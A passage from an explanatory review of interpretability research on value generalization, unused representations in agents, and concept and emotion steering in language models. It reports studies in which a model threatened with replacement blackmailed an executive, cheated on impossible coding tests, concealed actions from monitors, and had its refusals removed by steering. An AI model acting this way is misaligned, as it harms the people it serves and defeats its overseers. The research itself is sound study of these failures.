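A rise from 0.6 to 0.8 closes half the remaining gap, so G is 0.5. A fall from 0.6 to 0.3 gives −0.5.

The forecasts used only the models as they were before this training. For each value, the model wrote responses that supported it and responses that opposed it. One method took the difference between the two groups' average activations as the value's direction. Another estimated the direction in which training on such responses would push the activations. The forecast for a pair of values was the cosine between their directions. A higher cosine predicted that training on one value would strengthen the other more.

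Forecasts from the best activation-based methods had a rank correlation of 0.45 with the actual effects, while comparing written descriptions of the values gave only 0.05. Comparing the text of the supporting and opposing responses did much better than comparing descriptions but worse than using activations, so some of the useful information was in the text itself. A cosine is the same in both directions, but honesty training may affect kindness differently from how kindness training affects honesty. Liu and colleagues estimate that this limits the correlation for cosine-based forecasts to about 0.89.

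They also trained Qwen-3-8B on 64 different sets of six values. After each model gave a response that followed its values, they replaced that response with one that violated them and tested whether the model would still follow its values. Models were more likely to keep following their values if the directions for those six values had been similar before training (a correlation of 0.43). Similarity between the descriptions of the values did not significantly predict this.

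Hunter, Terry and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution*, give reasons for caution about such forecasts. They trained three models to show more of one trait at a time, from a list of 24 that included sycophancy, power-seeking and cooperation, and measured the effect on the other traits. Some effects were surprising: training for cooperation made all three models more willing to comply with harmful requests. These are the correlations between several forecasts and the actual effects:

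| Forecast | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Effects of the same training on the other two models | 0.71 |
| Average effect of training the same model on other traits | 0.58 |
| Effects of a prompt asking for the trait | 0.58 |
| Predictions by Claude Opus 5.5 | up to about 0.35 |
| Correlations between similar traits in people | 0.32 |

The second row means that much of the change depended little on which trait was being trained. Almost any training shifted each model in its own characteristic way, and Qwen3.5-9B moved back towards its base version.

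In an earlier version of the experiment, Hunter and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B-Base on 24 traits and measured how training on each one shifted the model's activations on 50 neutral prompts. All the shifts pointed in broadly similar directions. After the researchers removed the part the shifts had in common, traits that were opposites in the model's behaviour were no more opposed in its activations than random pairs were. Of six groups of traits that tended to change together in behaviour, only one, related to empathy, also appeared in the activations more clearly than chance would explain.

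This doesn't directly contradict Liu and colleagues, who measured activations before training and on text about the values. Neutral prompts may not bring out the differences between traits. But a general drift could explain some of their correlation. If kindness rises whatever the model learns, and its direction happens to be similar to most others, the cosines will seem to predict the effects of training on particular values. None of the five methods they compared accounts for this. To check, they could subtract each value's average change from the results and see whether the cosines still predict what remains.

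## Information a model represents but does not use

A probe can accurately read a concept from a model, yet the model may act as if the information were missing. This matters most for agents, language models that take a series of actions towards a goal. Some keep moving back and forth between two places even after observing that the way ahead is blocked. An agent in this loop may never have computed which move is better, or it may represent the better move but make a different one.

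### How to measure the value of an action

*Represented but Not Used* (Luo, Pan and colleagues, 2026) looked for representations of action value, the future reward expected from an action, in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct and GPT-OSS-20B.

In one task, the models had 24 steps to reach a goal on a 5-by-5 grid. At each step they saw only the four neighbouring cells, but the prompt listed everything they had seen so far. They reached the goal on 13% to 58% of 1,400 maps. The value of a move was minus the number of steps in the shortest remaining route on the known map, counting unseen cells as free.

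Suppose the agent is at (1, 1), the goal is at (1, 4), and the cell above the agent, (1, 2), is blocked. The goal is four steps away after a move left or right, but six after a move down, because the agent still has to go round the obstacle. The values for left, right and down are therefore −4, −4 and −6. A simple alternative is Manhattan distance, which counts steps as if there were no obstacles. It gives 4 for all three moves, and 2 for the blocked cell.

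The other task was WebShop, a simulated online shop. The models received an instruction, such as to find a quad-core media player for under $340, and then searched, clicked and bought. The reward, from 0 to 1, depended on how well the purchase matched the instruction. A shop has no map from which to calculate values, so Luo and colleagues estimated the value of clicking on a product by letting the model continue 40 times from that point and averaging the rewards.

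In the grid, a linear probe read the values of the four moves from the activation at the last token of the prompt. In the shop, a second linear probe used the difference between the activations for two products to predict which was worth more. Both probes used activations from before the model wrote anything.

Luo and colleagues compared the grid probe with Manhattan distance, and the shop probe with a score based on how many distinctive words a product shared with the instruction. The word score was already good at identifying the better product. In the grid, another probe predicted the distance from every cell to the goal. Where a known obstacle forced a detour, this probe was far more accurate than Manhattan distance, so it was using more information than the goal's position.

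### The probe is right and the choice is wrong

For each decision, Luo and colleagues checked whether the probe ranked the best action first and whether the model chose it:

| Task and model | Both right | Only the probe right | Only the choice right | Both wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid, Qwen 7B | 39.6% | 58.3% | 1.8% | 0.3% |
| Grid, GPT-OSS-20B | 62.2% | 37.5% | 0.1% | 0.2% |
| Grid, Qwen 32B | 64.0% | 34.2% | 0.2% | 1.6% |
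| Shop, Qwen 7B | 40.4% | 43.9% | 8.3% | 7.4% |
| Shop, GPT-OSS-20B | 42.5% | 39.8% | 12.7% | 5.0% |
| Shop, Qwen 32B | 40.4% | 39.8% | 9.5% | 10.3% |

The gap between the two middle columns always equals the difference in accuracy between the probe and the model. For Qwen 7B in the grid, the probe was right 97.9% of the time and the model 41.4%. The gap alone shows that the probe was more accurate, but it doesn't show how much the model's choices depend on the information the probe reads.

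In the shopping study, a model that used the information the probe reads should choose the better product more often when the probe is right. Qwen 7B chose the better product in 48% of the cases where the probe was right and 53% of those where it was wrong. For Qwen 32B the figures were 50% and 48%, and GPT-OSS-20B did markedly better when the probe was wrong. However, the study excluded pages on which the model picked the same product in all 48 attempts, and those choices may follow value more closely.

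### A direction learned from natural changes

Luo and colleagues then tried to make the models act on the information. In the grid, they made the smallest change to an activation that would make the probe output a chosen set of values. This hardly affected the models' choices at any layer. Larger changes along the probe's direction worked at some layers, but not consistently across the two tasks.

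One likely reason is that the best direction for reading a property can differ from the direction in which the property changes, as in the example of true and false statements about cities and animals. Luo and colleagues therefore learned a direction from natural changes, a method they call Natural Value Transport. In the grid, they compared prompts that were identical except that one cell was free in one and blocked in the other. In the shop, they compared two products on the same page. Each pair gives a difference in value, Δv, and a difference in activation, Δh. A regression then finds the B for which B·Δv best predicts Δh. With one value per pair, equal weights and no penalty on large weights, it is

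B = Σ(Δv·Δh) / Σ(Δv²)

Suppose one pair differs by 1 in value and by (3, 1) in activation, and another differs by 2 in value and by (5, 4) in activation. Then B = ((3, 1) + 2·(5, 4))/(1 + 4) = (2.6, 1.8). To raise the value by 0.5, one would add 0.5B = (1.3, 0.9) to the activation.

Edits of this kind shifted choices more consistently, especially in later layers. Edits of the same size in random directions did not, nor did edits made after scrambling the learned link between value and activation. In the grid, though, the learned direction includes anything else that changes when a cell becomes blocked, so it may work partly by representing an obstacle.

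The edits also had to be large. For the two Qwen models in the grid, they were nominally equivalent to making one move 12.5 steps better than another, whereas the moves in the example above differ by at most two steps. The models' choices therefore seem only weakly sensitive to normal-sized differences in value.

Results improved in both tasks when the probe selected the better action and the learned direction pushed the model towards it. On 100 new grid maps, success rose from 14% to 30% for Qwen 7B, from 58% to 64% for GPT-OSS-20B and from 59% to 68% for Qwen 32B. Steering may not have caused all of the improvement, because a separate rule replaced moves into known obstacles or off the map with the valid move the probe ranked highest.

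In the shop, steering raised Qwen 32B's reward the most, from 0.358 to 0.452 on 454 test episodes with at least one choice between several products. On the full set of 1,502 tasks, the unsteered model's reward was 0.293. If the 454 episodes are part of that set and the rest stayed the same, steering would raise the overall average by about 0.03, to 0.32. Qwen 7B scored 0.509 on the full set without steering.

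### Correct concepts and wrong answers

*Analogical Reasoning Inside Large Language Models* (Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson, 2025) found a similar separation in Llama 3.1. The prompts gave examples of a relation, such as "big → small", then a new word for the model to pair in the same way. Each relation appeared in English, in another language and as multiple-choice questions.

They used RSA to find which attention heads (the units that make up a layer's attention part) respond to the relation itself. For each head, they compared a table of similarities between its outputs on different prompts with an ideal table, which has a 1 for two prompts with the same relation and a 0 otherwise. They added up the outputs of the three best-matching heads to get what they call a concept vector. For antonyms, the average similarity was 0.8 between the vectors from English and French prompts, and 0.7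 between those from open-ended and multiple-choice prompts.

The model answered 132 of 300 open-ended prompts wrongly, but the concept vectors often still matched the right relation. This is less puzzling than the grid result, because a model can represent that the task calls for an antonym without being able to produce the antonym of a particular word. Opiełka and colleagues also note that some prompts may have had more than one good answer.

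No stable representation of "next" and "previous" was found. The best head scored 0.16 for these concepts, compared with 0.75 for the verbal relations. Even so, the 70B model was right 98% of the time on familiar lists such as the days of the week, and 62% when it had to pick the item before or after a marker in an arbitrary sequence. It must have used some other method, such as memorised lists.

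That method generalised badly. In one kind of puzzle, "abc" becomes "abd" and the model has to change "ghi" in the same way. The model solved 35% of these with the normal alphabet, 10% after the mildest reshuffling of the letters and none after the heaviest. Each alphabet had only 20 puzzles. The search covered only linear representations, so the model may represent "next" in a form the search could not detect.

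In *Causality ≠ Invariance*, Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2026) tested whether the attention heads that represent a relation also produce the answers, using seven relations and four models. They took a head's average output on normal prompts, inserted it into prompts with scrambled examples, and measured how much the probability of the right answer rose. The five heads with the largest effect never included any of the five that best represented the relation. The top 20 of each kind had at most four heads in common. Because this test changes one head at a time, it can miss a head whose effect other heads duplicate.

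Adding a concept vector to a model can change its answers, even though the heads that produce the vector seem to contribute little to the model's normal answers. When a prompt mixed antonyms with French translations, Llama 3.1 70B gave "sweet" a probability of only 2% as the response to "salty". Adding a concept vector taken from multiple-choice prompts raised this by 35 percentage points. A vector taken from the same prompts but built from the heads with the largest effect on answers mostly raised the probability of an opening bracket, which is part of the multiple-choice format.

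### Predicting success before the answer

Activations also contain information about whether the model will succeed. In *LLMs Encode Their Failures*, Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues (2026) trained linear probes on activations from the end of the prompt to predict whether a model would solve a problem. For Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on mathematics, the probe's AUROC was 0.84, compared with 0.64 for a predictor based on the question's words and 0.61 for one based on its length. On programming problems, the word-based predictor was almost as accurate as the probe for several models.

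The probes were less accurate for models that reasoned longer. As GPT-OSS-20B's reasoning setting went from low to high, its success rate in mathematics rose from 87% to 92%, while the probe's AUROC fell from 0.78 to 0.64. A small neural network still reached 0.76 at the high setting, so the information may have been present in a less linear form. These scores are averages over three sets of problems, one of which has only 30 questions, so small differences mean little.

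The problems that are hard for a model can differ from those that are hard for people. On problems from a school mathematics competition, probes predicted how hard each problem was for students with a rank correlation of 0.83 to 0.87, but predicted GPT-OSS-20B's own success rate with a correlation of only 0.40 to 0.64. Part of that difference is probably noise, since the researchers estimated the model's success rate from five attempts per problem. Even so, probes trained on the model's own results predicted its failures better than the students' difficulty scores did.

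People can use this information whether or not the model does. Lugoloobi and colleagues sent each problem to the model with the highest value of p − λc, where p is the predicted chance of success, c is the relative cost and λ is the weight given to cost. With λ = 0.2, a problem would go to a cheap model with p = 0.85 and c = 0.1 (a score of 0.83) over an expensive one with p = 0.95 and c = 1 (a score of 0.75). On one set of mathematics problems, this method matched the best model's accuracy at about 70% lower cost.

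*Context--Answer Metamodels* (2026) forecasts the activations a model will have while it answers, then applies probes to the forecast. This predicted behaviour better than probing the prompt's activations directly, though some of the gains were small.

### An agent's map and its goals

An agent may fail because it lacks the ability to succeed or because it does not use an ability it has. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025) defines goal-directedness as a model's tendency to use its capabilities for a goal, and estimates those capabilities from separate subtasks. A model that can average many measurements but stops after one is therefore capable but not very goal-directed.

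An agent may also pursue its goal sensibly using a wrong map. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested this by having GPT-OSS-20B cross fully visible grids of up to 15 by 15 cells. The researchers used a small neural network to decode the model's map of the grid from its activations. The decoded maps had about 70% of the cells right. On average, 57.9% of the moves that were mistakes on the real grid were the best moves on the decoded one.

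Some of these matches must be luck. In an open grid, two of the four moves are often equally good, so a mistake on the real map has a fair chance of being right on an inaccurate one. The share of matches was 88% in nearly open grids and 37% in mazes, as one would expect if luck played a part. Overall, the real map accounted for the agent's moves slightly better than the decoded map (87% against 82.5%, averaged over grid sizes).

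### Why a probe can do better than the model

When a probe is more accurate than a model's choices, the model may represent the answer without using it. But the probe may also have computed something the model did not, or the researchers may have scored the model against a target it was not optimizing for.

In Luo and colleagues' grid, it is hard to rule out that the probe computed value itself, because the prompt contained the agent's position, the goal and every known obstacle, and neither of their simple baselines was trained to predict value. Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (2026) tested this possibility more directly in *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*. Their models played repeated games in which the opponent chose between two actions with fixed probabilities. The researchers compared probes on the activations with linear predictors trained on the raw facts in the prompt. The predictors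 were close to chance on the type of opponent and the game's equilibrium, which take several steps to work out. The probes did better, so the model had probably carried out some of those steps. The predictors did nearly as well as the probes on the opponent's probabilities, which are close to a tally of past moves.

Sobotka and colleagues' best-known result is that the best response to the decoded probabilities would have earned more than the model's own play in about 95% of games. The size of the loss is more informative than this percentage, because even a model that chose the best action with 99% probability would earn slightly less on average than one that always chose it. Llama 3.1 70B closed only 34% of the gap between random and optimal play, and acting on the decoded probabilities would have closed 96% of the remainder. The model therefore did not use information that was easy to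 obtain, whether or not it had computed the probabilities itself.

A probe may also pick up an accidental difference between the cases it is meant to separate. *Interpretability without actionability* (Basu, Patel and colleagues, 2026) tested Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 400 medical cases, 144 of which needed urgent attention. A probe separated urgent from harmless cases with an AUROC of 0.98, but the model's answers flagged only 45% of the urgent ones. However, a doctor had written 132 of the urgent cases, while 188 of the 256 harmless ones were real patient messages. A probe that detected only who wrote the text would have an AUROC of 0.83. The 45% figure was also too low because the scoring relied on keywords, and a better version of the scoring gave 73%.

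A model may also be pursuing a different goal from the one being scored. Arghal and colleagues put a useless key in some of their grids. GPT-OSS-20B picked it up in 17% of runs, and 75% of its suboptimal moves went towards it. Those moves are errors if the only goal is to reach the exit, but they make sense if the model also favours collecting keys, perhaps because keys are useful in most games described in its training data.

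In *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) used GPT-OSS-20B's own moves to infer how much it valued each state of a grid with a key and a door, rather than assume its goal. They then calculated how much value each move lost compared with the best move, given the position and other facts they had decoded. The average loss was 0.47 when the model had to answer at once and 0.27 after it had reasoned, even though its position was harder to decode after reasoning. But in new states, the inferred values predicted only 29% of its immediate moves, barely above the 25% expected from guessing, and 45% of its moves after reasoning. Part of the drop in average loss may therefore come from a better estimate of the model's preferences.

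The best evidence that a model has information but fails to act on it comes from cases where the cause of the failure is visible, or where no probe is needed to show that the model has the information. Sobotka and colleagues found that models often gave the best action a probability above 0.9 when it was labelled "A", but much less when it was labelled "B". When the researchers switched the labels, the preference followed the letter, so a bias in the final choice was overriding what the models had inferred. Okcu and colleagues describe three cases in which the model correctly reported that a direction was blocked but still chose it. However, the report and the choice came from separate runs.

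*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) distinguishes two reasons a model might not use information it represents: it may not deploy an ability unless something prompts it to, or its representations may not be connected to its choice of action. If the model has the ability but isn't deploying it, more reasoning should help, and in tool use it does. *From Knowing to Acting* (2026) compared models' judgements of whether a task needed an external tool with whether they called one. In the instruct version of Qwen3-235B, the share of cases with a right judgement but a wrong action was 43 percentage points higher than the share with a wrong judgement but a right action. In the version that reasons first, the difference was 2 points. Luo and colleagues tested Qwen models that had no such reasoning mode and ran GPT-OSS-20B on its low reasoning setting, so the gaps they measured could be much smaller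 in agents that reason at length.

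## Changing a concept's representation while the model runs

Researchers test whether a model uses a concept representation by changing the representation while the model runs and checking whether the output changes. In most experiments, they add a concept direction to an activation, remove one from it, or replace the activation with one from another input.

### Adding, removing and swapping

Suppose the activation at some token is h = (3, 1), and a concept varies along v = (0.6, 0.8), which has length one. The projection of h onto v is 3 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8 = 2.6. A second input gives h′ = (1, −2) at the same position, and its projection onto v is −1.

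| Operation | Formula | Result | Closest method in neuroscience |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steering | h + αv, with α = 5 | (6, 5) | Stimulating tissue |
| Ablation | h − (h·v)v | (1.44, −1.08) | Making a lesion |
| Swapping | h′ in place of h | (1, −2) | None |

Steering raises the projection from 2.6 to 7.6, and ablation sets it to zero. A full swap transfers everything that differs between the two inputs. Researchers can also swap only the projection by ablating v from h and then adding −1 times v, which gives (0.84, −1.88).

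Swapping, or activation patching, helps find where a model keeps information. For example, a researcher can give a model the text "The Colosseum is in the city of" and save one layer's activation for the last token of "Colosseum". The researcher then runs "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of" and inserts the saved activation at the last token of "Tower". If the model now answers "Rome", the inserted activation carried enough information to determine the city.

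A swapped activation occurs for some input, whereas steering and ablation can produce activations that no input would. For example, if a projection normally lies between 2 and 4, setting it to zero gives it an abnormally low value rather than making the concept absent. Some researchers therefore replace the projection with its average.

### What a change in behaviour proves

Steering shows that a direction can move behaviour, but not that the model normally uses it. Suppose the network that labels stories by mood gave a little weight to its dog number, and answered "cheerful" whenever

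first number + 0.1 × second number > 0

Both numbers are always +1 or −1, so the dog number never determines the label. But if an experimenter adds 15 to the dog number of a gloomy story without a dog, the total rises from −1.1 to 0.4 and the label changes to "cheerful". Ablating the dog number changes no labels, which correctly indicates that the network's normal labels don't depend on it.

Removing a representation is a more direct test than steering of whether a model relies on it, although removal can miss this reliance if there is a backup copy elsewhere. Failed steering is also hard to interpret. Small edits along an action-value probe's direction left agents' moves unchanged, but that direction may have been the wrong one to edit.

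In amnesic probing, researchers train a linear probe for a property, project out the probe's direction from the model's activations, train a new probe on what remains, and repeat until no linear probe does better than chance. They then let the model continue from the altered activations and measure how much its behaviour changes. Yanai Elazar and colleagues introduced the method in 2021 and applied it to the language model BERT. They found that how accurately a probe could read a property did not predict how much removing the property affected BERT's guesses at missing words.

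Each round removes one more direction, and twenty rounds might damage a model whatever those directions encode. The usual control is to remove the same number of random directions and compare the damage. This control doesn't help if the property is correlated with something the model does use. In the collection where 90% of the dog stories are cheerful and 90% of the others are gloomy, the difference between the two groups' average hidden states is (1.6, 2), which mixes mood with dogs. Projecting out this direction shrinks the mood number of a cheerful dog story from 1 to 0.12, so a little noise could flip the label, even in the original network, which ignores dogs.

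### Steering more than 500 concepts

Researchers can now find directions that steer a model towards a wide range of concepts. In a 2026 study in *Science*, Beaglehole and colleagues looked for 512 concepts in five classes: fears, experts, moods, favourite places and personas (MIT News, *Exposing biases, moods, personalities, and abstract concepts hidden in large language models*). For each concept, their method compares about 100 related prompts with 100 others.

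An earlier paper, Beaglehole, Boix-Adserà and colleagues' *Aggregate and conquer* (2025), sets out the mathematics. At each layer, a nonlinear predictor learns to tell from the last token's activation whether a prompt involves the concept. For every training activation, the method then computes the predictor's gradient g, the direction in which its output rises fastest, and averages the products of each gradient with itself:

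M = average of g·gᵀ

The predictor is then refitted to give more weight to differences along the directions M emphasises, and the two steps repeat. The concept vector c is the direction with the most weight in the final M (its top eigenvector). To steer the model, one adds εc at every layer and every token. Each layer has its own c, and the strength ε is chosen for the concept.

Multiplying each gradient by itself stops opposite gradients from cancelling out. Suppose the gradient is (2, 1) for one activation and (−2, 1) for another. Their average is (0, 1), but M has 4 and 1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, so the method picks (1, 0), the direction the predictor is most sensitive to. M doesn't determine whether to use (1, 0) or (−1, 0), so *Efficient and accurate steering of Large Language Models through attention-guided feature learning* (2026) sets the sign by correlation with the labels.

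When Beaglehole and colleagues strengthened the concept "conspiracy theorist" in a model and asked about the "Blue Marble" photograph of the Earth, the model answered in the tone of a conspiracy theorist. Strengthening "anti-refusal" made a model explain how to rob a bank. The researchers also report that they could steer models towards some concepts where older methods had failed.

The nonlinear step mattered less for detecting concepts. On one test of spotting made-up answers with Llama-3.1-8B, combining nonlinear predictors from all layers gave 93.8% accuracy, compared with 92.9% for combining linear regressions. On a second test, which reused directions learned from the first, the linear version was slightly more accurate (84.0% against 83.7%).

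The method works for many concepts, which makes it useful for controlling models. But if adding a "fear of buttons" direction makes a model write about being afraid of buttons, few people would conclude that the model's everyday answers depend on that direction.

### Emotion concepts in Claude Sonnet 4.5

To connect steering with normal behaviour, researchers can check whether the directions that change a choice also predict it when nobody intervenes. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) did this with emotions in Claude Sonnet 4.5, made by their employer, Anthropic.

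The researchers began with 171 words for emotions, such as "happy", "desperate" and "brooding". For each emotion and each of 100 topics, the model wrote 12 short stories about a character feeling that emotion, 205,200 in all. The researchers fed the stories back into the model and averaged its activations over each story from the 50th token onwards, by which point the emotion should be clear. The vector for an emotion is the average over its stories minus the average over all emotions. To remove influences unrelated to emotion, they found the directions that accounted for half the variation in activations on neutral text and projected those out of every vector.

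The vectors respond to more than emotional words. When a user says they took the painkiller Tylenol, the "afraid" vector becomes more active as the stated dose rises to dangerous levels, even though nothing else in the prompt changes.

The arrangement of the vectors also resembles the one psychologists find in human emotions, which vary mainly in valence (how pleasant they are) and arousal (how intense they are). Among the 45 emotions that also appear in a study of human ratings, positions on the vectors' first principal component correlated with valence at 0.81, and positions on the second correlated with arousal at 0.66. Sofroniew and colleagues don't find this surprising, since a simple table of word embeddings might show similar structure.

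The emotion vectors mostly track whichever emotion is relevant to the current passage, not a lasting mood. In eight conversations where the user's feelings should differ from the assistant's, readings at the end of the user's message correlated only weakly (0.11) with readings just before the reply. Readings during the reply correlated much more strongly with those just before it (0.87) than with those at the end of the user's message (0.59).

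For the preference experiment, the researchers wrote a list of 64 activities and asked the model to choose between every pair in both orders, which makes 64 × 63 = 4,032 questions. From the choices they calculated an Elo score for each activity, like a chess player's rating. "Be trusted with something important to someone" scored 2,465, formatting data into tables 1,374, and defrauding elderly people 583.

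They then measured how strongly each emotion vector was active while the model read about each activity. The "blissful" vector's activation correlated with the activities' Elo scores at 0.71, and the "hostile" vector's at −0.74. Next, they steered the model while it read half of the activities, adding vectors half as long as a typical activation at that layer, and left the other half unsteered. Steering with "blissful" raised the steered activities' Elo scores by 212 points on average, and steering with "hostile" lowered them by 303. On the usual Elo scale, if the model had chosen an activity half the time against some alternative, it would now choose that activity about 77% or 15% of the time, respectively.

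Across 35 emotions, the correlation measured without steering predicted the size and direction of the steering effect (r = 0.85). The dog number would fail this test because it correlates with the label, but changing it by a normal amount has no effect. Many of the emotions differ mainly in valence, though, so they aren't 35 independent tests. A single direction from unpleasant to pleasant could produce much of the 0.85 correlation. The steering may also have changed how the model represented the activities themselves, so that it represented formatting tables as a more pleasant task.

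### Blackmail and cheating

The same vectors changed behaviour in longer scenarios. Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026), a shorter account of the study, describes one in which the model works as an email assistant. It learns from the company's emails that another AI system will soon replace it and that the executive in charge is having an affair. An unreleased early version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 used blackmail in 22% of runs across a set of such scenarios. Jeong's *Extracting and Steering Emotion Representations in Small Language Models* (2026) recounts that adding the "desperate" vector raised this rate to 72%, and adding the "calm" vector lowered it to zero.

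Adding a moderate amount of the "anger" vector increased blackmail, but with a large amount the model told the whole company about the affair, which destroyed its leverage. Reducing the "nervous" vector also increased blackmail.

In another experiment, the model was given coding tasks with impossible requirements, so it could pass the tests only by cheating (reward hacking). Activity of the "desperate" vector rose with each failed attempt, peaked when the model considered cheating, and fell once the cheating code passed the tests. Adding this vector increased cheating, and adding the "calm" vector reduced it. Sofroniew and colleagues report that emotion vectors also influence sycophancy.

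Subtracting the representation of "calm" led the model to cheat, with outbursts in capital letters. Adding "desperate" led to just as much cheating, but the model's reasoning was sometimes composed and methodical. Someone monitoring only the text would have noticed the agitation in the outbursts but not in the composed reasoning.

### Emotions or situations

Sofroniew and colleagues call these patterns "functional emotions" but don't claim that the model feels anything. In *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?*, the psychologists Goldenberg and Gross (2026) think even this term goes too far. Human fear narrows attention, speeds up decisions and prepares the body to act, and these effects last for a while. They argue that the vectors only influence what Claude writes, as any other feature of the context would, and are better described as representations of emotion concepts.

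Although the model performs the same sequence of steps for every token, the earlier tokens an attention head draws on depend on the activations, so an emotion vector could in principle narrow a model's attention. Researchers can't tell from blackmail rates whether it does, but they could find out by recording attention patterns during steering.

Peiris (2026), in *Functional Emotions or Situational Contexts?*, asks whether the vectors represent emotions at all. The model may instead represent its situation, such as having few options left, and the "desperate" vector may capture this because people describe such situations in desperate language. Steering with the vector could change behaviour under either explanation. If the directions for desperation and "few options left" had a cosine of 0.5, adding 4 units along the first would also add 2 units along the second, and the second could be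 what changes the behaviour.

Peiris's evidence comes from Anthropic's report on a later model, Claude Mythos Preview. Vectors for pleasant emotions made destructive actions more likely in that model, while vectors for unpleasant emotions and for character traits such as perfectionism made them less likely. Peiris suggests that fear and perfectionism both put the model in a careful, risk-aware context. Two unpleasant emotions can have different effects, so these results need not conflict with the finding that desperation precedes cheating, although she thinks they do. Fear often makes people cautious, while desperation often makes them reckless.

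Peiris also proposes measuring the emotion vectors during episodes in which the model concealed its actions. Anthropic had studied these episodes but reported only features from sparse autoencoders, such as "avoiding suspicion". If the emotion vectors did not change during the episodes, a monitor for desperation would miss some of the most worrying behaviour.

### Emotion vectors in open models

Several researchers have repeated parts of the study on open models and found similar geometry. Hollowell (2026), in *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model*, applied the published method to Gemma 2 27B, a base model, and found correlations of 0.72 with valence and 0.67 with arousal. He counts only valence as replicated, because the arousal component depended on using all 171 emotions and the later layers. With random sets of 27 emotions, the median correlation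 with arousal fell to 0.43.

The correlation with valence was already 0.48 in the embeddings, before the first layer, so a human-like arrangement of emotions is weak evidence of how a model uses them. *Shared Emotion Geometry Across Small Language Models* (2026) likewise concludes that models largely share the same emotion representations, and that differences in compliance between them arise after those representations.

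The blackmail result has not replicated as clearly. *Gemotions*, a repetition of the study on Gemma 4 31B, ran 100 trials in each of four conditions:

| Change to activations | Blackmail rate |
|---|---|
| Subtract "calm" | 91% |
| Add "desperate" | 89% |
| None | 86% |
| Add "calm" | 82% |

The order is as expected, but the largest of the six gaps, between 91% and 82%, has a p-value of about 0.06 before correcting for multiple comparisons. The model also nearly always chose blackmail anyway, so the rate had little room to increase. The experiment neither confirms nor contradicts the result for Claude.

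Steering the emotional tone of text is much easier. Jeong used 20 emotions and nine models with 124 million to 3 billion parameters. A separate classifier detected the intended change of emotion in 37 of 40 scenarios. In GPT-2, a calming vector had a sharp threshold. Raising its strength from 0.01 to 0.02 lowered the classifier's probability of anger from 0.945 to 0.041.

*Valence-Arousal Subspace in LLMs* (Sun, Yan and colleagues, 2026) tested whether steering changes a model's decisions as well as its tone. The researchers found one direction for valence and one for arousal in Llama 3.1-8B, and steered with each. Without steering, the model agreed with the user's stated opinion on a set of political questions 78% of the time. Lowering arousal reduced agreement to 61%, and raising arousal by the same amount increased agreement to 84%. Higher arousal also made the model refuse fewer harmful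 requests.

The researchers' explanation is that refusals and helpful answers begin with different words, and the arousal direction happens to point away from the refusal words and towards the helpful ones. This doesn't require anything like an emotion. "I can't" appeared in 77% of refusals and in no helpful answers. When the researchers froze the scores of 21 such words at their values for the first word of the answer, so that the model could not adjust them as it wrote, refusals fell from 86.5% to 26%. Freezing the scores of 21 random words changed nothing. A direction for an emotion can therefore change a decision partly by making particular words more likely.

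### Controls for steering experiments

Any large change to an activation might disturb a model, so the basic control is to add random vectors of the same length as the concept vector. In Sun and colleagues' experiments, adding random vectors left refusal rates within 2 or 3 percentage points of normal.

A random direction is a weak control because it is nearly perpendicular to almost everything the model represents. In the steering experiment in *Language Models Act on Hidden Valence*, Berg and Kaiser (2026) therefore also used directions for other concepts as controls.

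Researchers told a model that it was in a zone with a meaningless name, such as "Zone K7", and had it describe its experience there. The model visited two zones six times each and then chose one to continue in. During visits to one of the zones, the researchers added a direction that separates pleasant from unpleasant states, and they stopped adding it before the model chose.

The steered descriptions became more pleasant or unpleasant, so the model could have chosen a zone based on the wording. In a second version, the researchers therefore had the model write all its descriptions without steering, then reread them with steering applied only during the passages about one zone. The text was now identical in every condition, and only the model's cache differed. The cache stores intermediate results for earlier tokens, which the model uses when it processes later ones. Pleasant steering still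 made the model favour the zone, and unpleasant steering made it avoid the zone. The effect was robust in five of seven models.

The study used several further checks:

- **Dose and sign.** The preference grew with the strength of the steering and reversed when the direction did. Some other concept directions put models off a zone whether the researchers added or subtracted them, which looks like a general reaction to disturbance.
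- **A reversed question.** When the researchers asked which zone the model would rather avoid, the effect changed sign, so the steering had not just made the zone's name more likely.
- **Other concepts.** Directions for indoor or outdoor, large or small, and fast or slow had smaller effects than valence in the five models.
- **Random directions.** When the researchers combined the two questions, valence beat the strongest of 24 random directions in all seven models. If valence were no different from a random direction, this would happen 4% of the time in any one model.
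- **Memory.** Most models could still repeat the passages accurately, so the steering had not simply scrambled what they had read.

The researchers also gave one model, OLMo-2-32B, a tool that removed the steering. The model used the tool on about 35% of turns under strong unpleasant steering, 21% under weaker unpleasant steering, 7% under random directions and 4–5% under pleasant steering.

The steering seems to have made the model treat the zone itself as good or bad, so these results don't show that the model was acting on a state of its own. Steering the passages changed the model's choice just as much when they described visits by a person called Maya. The model also predicted that a third person, who had never been to either zone, would share the preference.

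The base version of OLMo-2-32B represented valence but showed almost none of this effect. The effect appeared mainly in a later stage of training, when the model learned from pairs of better and worse answers. The valence direction hardly changed between the versions, so training seems to have connected an existing representation to the model's choices.

Researchers need to measure steering's side effects separately, because a model that writes nonsense also stops refusing. At the strongest setting, Sun and colleagues' arousal steering cut refusals of harmful requests from 87% to 5%, but 29–71% of the outputs under such steering were abnormal, depending on the direction and benchmark. At two-thirds of that strength, refusals fell only to about 60%. A strength that is safe for one model may also ruin another's output. Jeong measured perplexity, which is higher when text is less predictable.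 Between the weakest and strongest steering, it rose from 30 to 52 for GPT-2 but from 15 to 1,870 for the base version of Llama-3.2-3B, whose text became incoherent.

### Predicting changes in character from training data

Steering lasts only while someone adds the vector, but further training can move a model's activations in the same direction permanently. In 2025, Runjin Chen and colleagues used this to predict how training data would change a model's character, including traits such as malice, sycophancy and a tendency to make things up. For each trait, they prompted a model to show it in some replies and avoid it in others. They took the average activation over the replies that showed the trait, subtracted the average over those that avoided it, and called the result a persona vector.

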